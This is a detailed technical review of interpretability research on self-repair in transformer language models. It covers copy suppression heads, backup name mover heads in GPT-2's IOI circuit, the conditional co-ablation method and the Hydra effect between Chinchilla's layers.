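Lowering a token's logit by a small amount s changes the average loss by about s(q − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token and q is how often the token is correct. Suppression helps when the model is overconfident, with p greater than q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, lowering the logit by 1 reduces the average loss by about 0.20. If q is also 0.8, the same change increases it by about 0.10. A head that suppresses repeated words can therefore lower the logits of many correct answers and still be useful on average, provided that the model would otherwise overrate those words.

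Most heads concentrate the model's output on a few tokens and add to its overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 spreads the output over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, more strongly than any other head. Heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out for this effect. Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions slightly. Removing its direct path to the output raises the model's average loss by about 0.010, from 3.03, and removing its effects through later components raises it by about 0.002.

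Negative heads may form for reasons other than better calibration. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that early heads learn to copy words too readily and that negative heads then form to correct them. A third possibility is that GPT-2's shared input and output matrix makes it predict the current token again, which a negative head could counteract. But models with separate matrices have negative heads too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

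Following models through training could help to separate these ideas. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests IOI during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three models tend to give a higher probability to the repeated name, "John", than to the right answer. Pythia-160M's lowest accuracy was 32%, compared with 50% for guessing. A group of heads was already copying "John" in this period, and replacing their outputs with averages improved the logit difference in all three models.

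The head that most strongly suppresses "John" at the end of training was barely active at that earlier point. In Pythia-160M, it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, that share was 85% and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way.

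The second theory predicts this order, with copying first and suppression later. But Dahiya and Blondin did not change how copying develops to see whether suppression changes with it, so something else in training could have caused the order. Unlike 10.7, their heads lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps on IOI. The heads attend to a name and lower its logit, but this does not establish that they attend to it because earlier layers predict it, as copy suppression requires.

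### Anti-induction heads and other models

Copy suppression can also explain anti-induction heads, which attend to the same tokens as induction heads but lower those tokens' logits. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head predicts "sat". A copy suppression head in a later layer would attend to the earlier "sat" because the model is predicting that word, and lower its logit. The head would seem to detect the repeated pattern itself, but it would only be responding to the induction head's output.

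If so, the same heads should suppress the repeated token in random sequences and the correct name in IOI. McDougall and colleagues scored heads on both tasks in GPT-2, SoLU models (named after their activation function) and Pythia models, including one with more than 6 billion parameters. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. A researcher who studied only one task could easily have concluded that these heads were specific to it.

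The match between copy suppression and anti-induction is imperfect, since on ordinary text some heads suppress copying but have no anti-induction effect, and others do the reverse. For larger models, the evidence is only behavioural, because McDougall and colleagues did not trace the mechanism as they did for head 10.7.

Copy suppression heads also appear in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The clearest examples are head 26.28 in the smaller model and head 30.24 in the larger. Their direct effects were much weaker than those in GPT-2 small, perhaps because more heads share the work. On IOI, the effects were weaker still, and the heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. Llama-2 may therefore solve IOI differently, and the opposition between name movers and negative name movers may occur only in smaller models.

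Heads can also suppress the original answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies a head that does this in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Negation changes what the head reads from the answer tokens, and undoing this change made the original answer about 14% more probable. Suppression may be a secondary part of how models handle negation, as *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds it weaker than building a representation of the negated meaning.

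### How suppression becomes self-repair

If researchers ablate the name movers, the residual stream at "to" contains a weaker prediction of "Mary". The copy suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, then attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit by less. This weaker suppression partly offsets the loss of the name movers, so the logit difference falls by less than their direct effect, even if the model has no spare copy of them.

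McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only what the two negative heads received from the name movers. They replaced it with the name movers' output on sentences containing three different names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their preference for "Mary" therefore depends almost entirely on the name movers.

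The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. Head 10.7 normally weakens a prediction before 11.10 reads it. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 receives a stronger prediction and suppresses it more. Self-repair can therefore preserve the suppression of a token, as well as the support for a token when a name mover is lost.

To estimate how much of the repair on IOI comes from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later component before and after ablating the name movers. If x is a component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards, the share of self-repair due to component c is

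(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

A component can account for a large share of the restoration without ever supporting the right answer. For example, if a negative head's contribution rises from −2 to −1, it has restored 1, which is 40% of the total if the later components together restore 2.5. The measured share for heads 10.7 and 11.10 together was 39%.

This is 39% of the net change, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction. The figure applies to one task in one model, under one ablation. It is not entirely clear which heads were ablated, since the description mentions all three name movers but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9. That affects the total, because name mover 10.0 would count among the repairing heads if it were left in place. Much of the other 61% comes from backup heads, which begin to support "Mary".

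McDougall and colleagues found that the 39% is only partly due to name movers writing the unembedding direction of "Mary" and the negative heads' queries detecting it. They split the name movers' output into parts parallel and perpendicular to that direction, then measured how much each contributed to head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over the first "John". The perpendicular part contributed slightly more, but strengthening the parallel part did make the negative heads attend more to "Mary".

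The account fails more clearly for backup heads. Removing the unembedding direction from the name movers' output where it enters the later heads' queries changed most backup heads' contributions very little. Strengthening this direction did not reliably make backup heads attend less to "Mary", although the name movers' full output does.

On ordinary text too, head 10.7 often attends much less to the words it would suppress when its query contains only their unembedding directions. It is unknown what the part of the query perpendicular to those directions represents. It may be another way of representing the same prediction, since it seems to matter on the same prompts as the unembedding part, and on IOI the same heads write both. The 95.7% figure calculated from the weights is therefore evidence of what the head could do with an ideal query, but the head also uses other information in its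 real queries.

### How much of the output opposes the answer

Negative heads are the easiest opposing components to name, but they account for only a small part of the opposition in a model. Oskin found a median ratio of seven to one between opposing contributions and net support, which means that for every logit of net support, about 8 logits favour the predicted token and 7 oppose it.

This doesn't mean that nearly half of all heads are negative, because much of the cancellation may occur within individual heads. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 of the attention channels that Oskin counted separately. Some of the cancellation also doesn't depend on the text, since about half of the total in GPT-2 small consists of constant amounts that components add at every position.

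Oskin also tested whether models reject a wrong answer by suppressing it. The test pairs passages that share their last four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different answers, for example X after the first and Y after the second. In the second passage, X is plausible but not predicted. If the model had a circuit for rejecting X there, it should suppress X unusually strongly.

In GPT-2 small, the losing token was not suppressed more than another likely token. The contributions against it were 0.86 times those in its favour, compared with 0.88 for another of the model's fifty most likely tokens and 1.01 for a random token. Removing the eight components that most lowered the losing token's logit raised that logit by 1.6, while the same procedure for the other likely token raised its logit by 1.8. Five other models gave similar results. The losing token's total contribution was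 usually positive, and it lost because the winner's total was larger.

These results are compatible with copy suppression by head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Half of that head's benefit comes from 5% of predictions, so a median over a hundred pairs of passages could easily miss it. Copy suppression also requires the losing token to appear earlier in the text, and the pairs were not chosen to ensure this. However, the results make it unlikely that models usually choose between two candidates by targeted suppression.

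Components can also counteract one another without suppressing the likely answer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. They did not find this in GPT-2. MLP layers can also erase part of what earlier attention layers wrote. This matters for self-repair because the erasure may weaken when the attention output it targets is removed.

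## Backup heads that take over when the main heads are removed

When GPT-2 small's three name mover heads are removed, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress "Mary" less, which makes up for part of the loss. Backup heads provide much of the remaining compensation. They normally contribute little to the choice of "Mary" but contribute considerably more after the removal.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers, since most kinds of head in their circuit have several copies. They mean-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Rushing and Nanda date the discovery of self-repair to this experiment.

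They then repeated the path patching they had used to find the name movers, but with the name movers ablated. Several heads whose direct effect had been only slightly positive were now the main contributors. Some of these were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. Of the others, they kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behaviour.

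### What the eight heads do beforehand

Wang and colleagues also found that only half of the eight backup heads behave like name movers when the name movers are intact.

| Heads | Mostly attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | "Mary", as a name mover does |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | mainly "John" |
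| 9.7 | the second "John" | apparently the subject of the clause, "John" |

The other four are therefore not spare name movers. A head that copies both names equally has almost no effect on the logit difference, but it would increase the difference if its attention moved towards "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not establish whether this happens, and describe the mechanism as unclear.

Some of the less obvious backup heads have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the circuit and mean-ablated every head outside it, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads one after another lowered it to 0.81. The largest drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model. Four other backups had already been removed, so the model had fewer substitutes left.

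### How much the backups contribute

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal of the name movers and measured how the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference changed.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

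(The first three rows do not add up exactly to the last, partly because MLP layers contribute too.)

Removing the main heads took away 2.52 logits of direct support for "Mary", but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.28. The backups' contribution tripled, rising by 1.11, and the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much. Those 133 include the two negative heads, so weaker suppression probably explains a large part of their increase. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one of the negative heads, 10.7, even began to favour "Mary" slightly.

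Gupta and colleagues found a comparable split in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and the net response of all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51.

Gong and colleagues also removed both groups together in GPT-2 small. Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about the same as removing the name movers alone. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the two individual effects (0.67). Removing either group alone therefore understates its importance. About half of the original logit difference remained after all eleven heads were removed, so other parts of the model can also distinguish the names.

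Results for individual backup heads are less consistent. In the same experiment, the direct contribution of head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21. But Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in heads 10.1 and 10.6 when they changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from the original signal to that of a prompt with the names exchanged. Head 11.2 responded most among the backups. Its contribution rose by about 0.13 when the name movers' signal was removed, compared with 0.89 for the negative head 10.7. The two studies changed the name movers and measured a head's contribution differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the list of eight is approximate and that whether a head belongs on it depends on the test.

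### Why one study found a 5% drop and the other 11%

Gong and colleagues reported a fall from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, or 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The absolute falls are closer, at 0.28 logits for Gong and colleagues and about 0.18 for Wang and colleagues, whose starting value was 3.56.

The two experiments differed in their ablation method, among other things. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps the part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on the names. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes that part too. The choice of ablation also affects the circuit's faithfulness score, so it could plausibly matter here.

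The prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with the names in both orders, while Gong and colleagues used a single template in their main experiment, always with the right answer first. GPT-2 small uses partly different signals for the two orders. The lower starting value means that the model was less confident on these prompts to begin with.

Sampling could also explain a little of the gap. In another experiment with the same type of ablation, Gong and colleagues saw a 9% fall, from 2.58 to 2.36. Neither paper varies the factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

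Even a single type of ablation varies in strength across pairs of prompts. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, mean ablation of heads 9.6 and 9.9 is very close to 0 (no signal) on a typical pair, but it falls outside −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. The 5% is therefore an average over ablations of quite different strengths.

### Scoring a head by how much its importance grows

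Wang and colleagues found the backups by examining the heads' direct effects on two particular names. Gong and colleagues wanted a more general method, which they call conditional co-ablation. A researcher chooses a set of main heads, and the method ranks every other head by

score = (effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed) − (effect of ablating it with them present)

Suppose that a model has one main head, which adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". A backup head adds 2 only if the main head is missing. A steady head always adds 1, and an irrelevant head adds nothing. The logit of "John" stays at 0. The intact model then has a logit difference of 3, and it still has a logit difference of 3 without the main head, because the backup steps in. Ablating each of the other heads has these effects:

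| Head | Loss with the main head present | Loss with the main head removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column does not distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head. The second column does, but the steady head also has a high value there because it is important, even though it is not a backup. When the first column is subtracted from the second, only the backup has a high value.

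The actual method measures an effect on all the model's logits, so it doesn't need to know which names matter. If an ablation changes the logit of token t by vₜ, and the intact model gives that token probability pₜ, the size of the effect is

E = Σₜ pₜ (vₜ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σₜ pₜ vₜ

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities as they were. In the example, if "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens, the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.953. A change of 2 in its logit then has size 2² × 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.18. The backup scores 0.18 and the other two heads score 0.

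Because E squares the changes, the score does not depend on their direction. A head that starts to favour "John" after the main heads are removed can score as highly as one that starts to favour "Mary".

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some methods cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. The proof constructs a model much like the one in the example. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed. Let a be the backup's activation, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the backup is ablated. The model computes

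logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · a] · w

where w is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. The irrelevant head also has an activation of 1, but it does not appear in the formula.

With the main heads present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a, so ablating the backup changes nothing. The gradient with respect to a, (1 − q) · w, is also zero. Both results also hold for the irrelevant head. Any score based only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore be the same for both heads.

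Once the main heads are removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals a. The backup head now supplies all of w, so ablating it removes the answer. Ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

The proof shows that such scores can fail, but not how badly they fail in real models. The backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant, since together they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. The proof also covers only measurements of one head at a time, so comparing heads with one another might still reveal backups in an intact model.

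With one main head, the change in a candidate head's effect equals the loss from removing both heads minus the losses from removing each alone. In the example, this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. With three main heads, the change is the sum of every interaction between the candidate and one, two or all three of them. This follows from algebra and holds for any model. Researchers can therefore measure the whole sum with two ablations per candidate, without testing every combination.

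Interactions with several main heads at once seem to add little on IOI. A version of the score that includes only interactions with one main head at a time finds the backup heads almost as well, although it needs twice as many runs of the model.

### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers, with Wang and colleagues' eight backups as the correct answers. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that is not one of the eight. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

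| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a gradient-based approximation to patching, in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, and the way of measuring an effect matters much less. When Gong and colleagues took the same before-and-after difference with AtP*, its AUC rose to 0.938.

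Even with an AUC of 0.941, a fair number of the top-scoring heads are not known backups, because backups are so rare. The eight highest-scoring heads include four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 include six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gives an AUC of 0.984 and puts all eight known backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction, partly because dividing by an effect close to zero is unstable.

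The method depends on removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt the task and changed the output. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69. So the method does not simply pick out heads that react to any damage. It also does not depend on changes in normalisation, since it worked even better with normalisation held fixed.

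This also means that the researcher has to know roughly which heads are the main ones. Missing some is not a serious problem, as removing a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm, as adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

This test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favours any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of its five heads are known backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. The method's AUC on this list was 0.983, so circularity cannot explain most of its success.

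But the same exercise shows that the intact model contains plenty of information about which heads are backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" from the final position gives an AUC of 0.96 on the original list. Ranking them by how closely their outputs grow and shrink with those of the name movers from prompt to prompt gives 0.93, also without removing any heads. These methods use information about the task or about relations between heads, which the proof does not cover. The score of 0.665 is therefore the best among the standard methods for ranking heads by importance, not a limit on what one can learn from an intact model.

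### Freezing the backups

A head whose contribution grows after an ablation may still be unnecessary for the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the eight backups' outputs at the final position to their values from the intact model. This preserved the backups' usual contribution but prevented them from compensating for the missing heads. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

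This is good evidence that the backups' response helps to preserve the answer. But 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution, probably because other components also respond to the freezing. If the backups stay at their usual level, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, and the negative heads have less to suppress. Freezing one source of repair can therefore increase the repair from another, so 0.57 doesn't measure the backups' share of the total repair.

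Freezing other sets of eight heads gave these further losses:

| Frozen heads | Known backups among them, on average | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Highest by conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Highest by AtP* in the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Highest by activity in step with the name movers | 3 | 1.97 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Freezing the set of heads chosen by AtP* does more than twice as much damage as freezing all eight known backups, even though the set contains none of them. A large loss shows that a set of heads takes part in the repair, but not that they are backups. For instance, freezing a negative head at its usual strength would also cause a loss, because the head could not reduce its suppression of "Mary".

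Gong and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they added heads to a version of the circuit that lacked the backups, and checked whether removing the name movers then affected it in the same way as the whole model (a form of the completeness criterion). Before any heads were added, the gap between the circuit and the model was 0.47. Adding the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for the documented circuit. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those heads is a known backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

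The second test removed the chosen heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average across prompts, a modest improvement on the 1.24 for random heads. The improvement was larger for the predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

### Other mechanisms and other models

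No other circuit has a documented list of backups like the one for IOI, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test the method on other circuits. They removed a set of main heads, froze each remaining head in turn, and used the further loss to measure how much repair that head provides. They then checked whether heads with higher scores also provided more repair on prompts they had not used for scoring.

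The test covered four kinds of main head, with three prompt formats each. The rank correlation between score and repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It averaged about 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The 12 cases are not independent, because each kind of head appears in three of them.

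The method can find a few important backups even when the correlation is low, because the correlation covers all the heads, and the order of the many heads that do almost nothing is mostly noise. For name movers, the correlation is only 0.20, but the AUC is 0.941. The other mechanisms have no list of known backups to check the top of the ranking against. The results therefore support a weak general tendency, but don't show that the method can reliably find backups outside IOI.

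Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four induction heads plus ten random heads. Conditional co-ablation takes about six minutes on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B.

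But a method can do well on this test by finding any important heads, whether or not they are backups. AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better on average than conditional co-ablation, with a factor of 6.9 compared with 6.7. In three of the eight models, removing the next strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. The method's clear advantage over standard methods on IOI has therefore not carried over to induction.

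Gupta and colleagues found stronger evidence that backup heads exist in other models by running freezing tests on IOI in six Pythia models. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to reduce direct support by about 0.8 logits. On one set of prompts, they identified the smallest group of other heads that accounted for 90% of the helpful response. They then froze this group on new prompts, with and without the copy suppression heads.

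| Model | Backup heads frozen | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

(A negative loss means that the model favoured the right name more strongly than before the damage.)

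Freezing the backups made the loss worse in every model, so GPT-2 is not the only model with backup heads. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one kind of repair can also replace another. Almost all of the model's helpful response comes from a single head, whose contribution rises by more than a logit. But freezing this head lowers performance by only 0.10, and the model still does better than before the main heads were removed. The full expected loss appears only when the suppression heads are frozen too.

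In the three largest models, more than half of the expected loss remains even when every head is free to respond. The backups still help, but the remaining heads together restore little. In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing 34 heads increases the loss by 0.30 logits, but the net response of all the heads outside the removed and suppression groups is only 0.07. This difference may be partly because Gupta and colleagues froze only heads that respond helpfully and left free any that respond harmfully. They suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more opposing changes, but they have not tested this.

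Further training may also change how much a model can repair itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily during fine-tuning on IOI, until the pattern changed abruptly. The suggested explanation, that fine-tuning creates more backup heads, is a guess, and the experiment did not count them.

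## The Hydra effect between whole layers

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in a small model, on a task whose main heads they already knew. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a model about 60 times larger, on prompts about facts, and removed whole layers instead of chosen heads. The Hydra effect is what they often saw after ablating one attention layer: a later attention layer added more to the answer's score. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the likely answer, also lowered it by less after the ablation.

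### The model and the prompts

The model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 32 layers. Its developers trained it without dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training (a later section explains why this matters).

The data are 1,209 short prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". McGrath and colleagues call the dataset Counterfact and mistakenly credit it to Wang and colleagues' paper on IOI. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced CounterFact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a method for editing the facts a model has learned.

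The 1,209 prompts are only part of CounterFact. They almost certainly come from a file of "known" facts on the Bau Lab's website, which has exactly 1,209 entries, including the one about Honus Wagner. Meng and colleagues report that they collected such prompts by letting GPT-2 XL continue statements from CounterFact and keeping the cases in which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word.

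A model can complete many of these prompts without recalling a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 prompts and judged that a model probably completes 510 of them using heuristics, such as inferring a nationality from the sound of a name. They thought a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers to 365 because the subjects are too obscure. They also found that late MLP layers at the final token are critical for guesses and heuristics, while exact recall depends more on middle MLP layers. An average over all the prompts may therefore mix different mechanisms, including in the late MLP layers that matter for self-repair.

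### Two measures that barely agree

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer at the final token of the prompt. They measured both effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn and averaged the results. On average, this brought the layer's direct effect close to zero, as an ablation should.

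The two measures were weakly correlated except in the last layers. The direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts, which is the pattern self-repair produces.

In the early layers, the two measures disagree for a different reason. These layers have almost no direct effect, but ablating them does a lot of damage because later layers use their output. In the last layers the two measures agree, since few layers remain to respond to the ablation.

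The ablation changes a layer's output only at the final token, which may make compensation possible. Meng and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers matter most at the last token of the subject ("Wagner"), while attention matters more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that the MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention then copies them to the final token. If Chinchilla works the same way, the information about baseball is still available at "Wagner" after the ablation and a later attention layer can copy it, though McGrath and colleagues did not test this.

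### From layer 18 to layer 20

To find where the compensation comes from, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In their main example, they ablated attention layer 18, which contributes a lot to the answer. This cannot affect earlier layers. Attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers contributed almost exactly as much as before.

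Many of the later MLP layers had a negative direct effect on the likely token in the intact model. After the ablation, their effects were still negative but weaker.

Layer 20 might only be making up for the lost logits, or it might also be supplying information that other layers would have read from layer 18. The unchanged attention layers are consistent with both possibilities, because they may not depend on layer 18, or layer 20 may have replaced the information they use. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once. They also describe the individual examples as largely anecdotal, so they then ablated every layer on every prompt.

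### Adding more or cancelling less

A toy model in the same paper separates the two responses. Let x be what the ablated layer adds to the logit and f what the later layers add. The final logit is

y = x + f(x, u)

where u stands for the input. In the intact model x equals u, and ablation sets x to 0. Two choices of f make the ablation harmless:

- *Erasure:* f = −x. The later layers cancel whatever the earlier layer wrote.
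- *Hydra effect:* f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later layers do nothing until the earlier one is missing, and then supply the same amount.

With u = 2, the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydra effect, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hydra effect, ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the ablated layer has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, and the contribution of the later layers rises by 2. Only the later layers' contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two cases. "Repair" is a poor description of the first case because the earlier layer's contribution never reached the output, so there was nothing to restore. An erasing layer only has to read x, while a layer that takes over has to obtain u in some other way.

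Real layers can do some of each. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit, a later attention layer adds 0.5, and the late MLP layers together subtract 1.2, for a total of 1.3. If we ablate the earlier attention layer, the later one adds 1.1 and the MLP layers subtract only 0.4, for a total of 0.7. The later attention layer restores 0.6 and the MLP layers restore 0.8, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

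The toy version of the Hydra effect is a switch, but a full ablation cannot show whether the real response is a switch or gradual. The gradual function f = u − x gives the same values as the switch in the intact model and after a full ablation. The two differ only when x is partly reduced. If x is reduced from 2 to 1, the switch gives f = 2 and a logit of 3, while the gradual function gives f = 1 and leaves the logit at 2. Ahmad and colleagues make the same objection to earlier research on self-repair, and the section after next covers their alternative.

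### How compensation changes with depth

McGrath and colleagues define the compensatory effect of an ablation as the sum of the changes in direct effect over all later layers:

CE = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

In the example with two kinds of response, the compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. They calculated this effect for every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablated layer, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the compensatory effect on a prompt from the layer's direct effect on that prompt.

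Such a fit gives two figures that are easy to confuse. The variance explained measures how predictable the compensation is, and the slope measures how much of the loss the compensation makes up for. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but its slope would be only 0.1.

The fit is best at layer 23, where it explains 92% of the variance, and poor for early layers and the last few. The slope is below one for every layer after layer 13, so the compensation is incomplete. At the middle layers, where the effects are strongest, the later layers restore about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer contributed 2 logits, ablating it would lower the final logit by about 0.6.

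The source of the compensation also changes with depth. When the ablated layer is early, changes in later attention layers contribute considerably more. By layer 22 the response of the MLP layers is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLP layers that erase less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but in their own breakdown, very little of it comes from another attention layer taking over. The best evidence for the Hydra effect in this narrow sense comes from ablations of earlier layers, such as layer 18.

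The 70% could depend on how the researchers fix the normalisation factor σ. They use its value in "the forward pass", but don't specify whether that is the intact run or the ablated one. If it is the ablated run, some of the measured compensation could be a change in σ. The two kinds of response don't depend on this choice, because a change in σ multiplies every layer's direct effect by the same factor. It could not make layer 20's direct effect grow while its neighbours' stay the same, or make positive contributions larger and negative ones smaller.

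### What a whole layer hides

The name "Hydra effect" is misleading. The Hydra of Greek myth grows two heads for every one cut off and ends up stronger, but when a layer of Chinchilla is ablated, sometimes only one later layer contributes more, and the answer's logit still falls on average. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both differences in a footnote. They also never looked at individual attention heads.

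Measuring a whole layer's direct effect has a real limitation, since that effect is the sum of what the layer's heads contribute. Suppose that some heads in layer 20 add 1.5 to the answer's logit and others add −1, for a total of 0.5. The total could rise to 1.1 because the helpful heads now add 2.1, or because the negative heads now add only −0.4. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of change occur when the name movers are removed. The increase at layer 20 could come from backup heads, weaker suppression, or both. Measuring attention layers and MLP layers separately shows where a response occurs, but it doesn't fully distinguish stronger support for the answer from weaker suppression of it.

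Ablating a whole layer also removes helpful and harmful heads together, so their effects partly cancel before anything downstream responds. This method can't show whether the same heads respond on every prompt, or what they detect in the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues list both as open questions, along with how often the effect occurs on text other than factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda later studied some of these questions by ablating one head at a time.

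### Direct evidence of erasure

The MLP layers in Chinchilla look as if they erase part of what attention layers write, but a smaller contribution after an ablation is indirect evidence. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one head's output through a four-layer model and traced what removes it. For a head's output b and the residual stream a, they calculated

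projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is about 1 when the stream contains all of b and 0 when it contains none.

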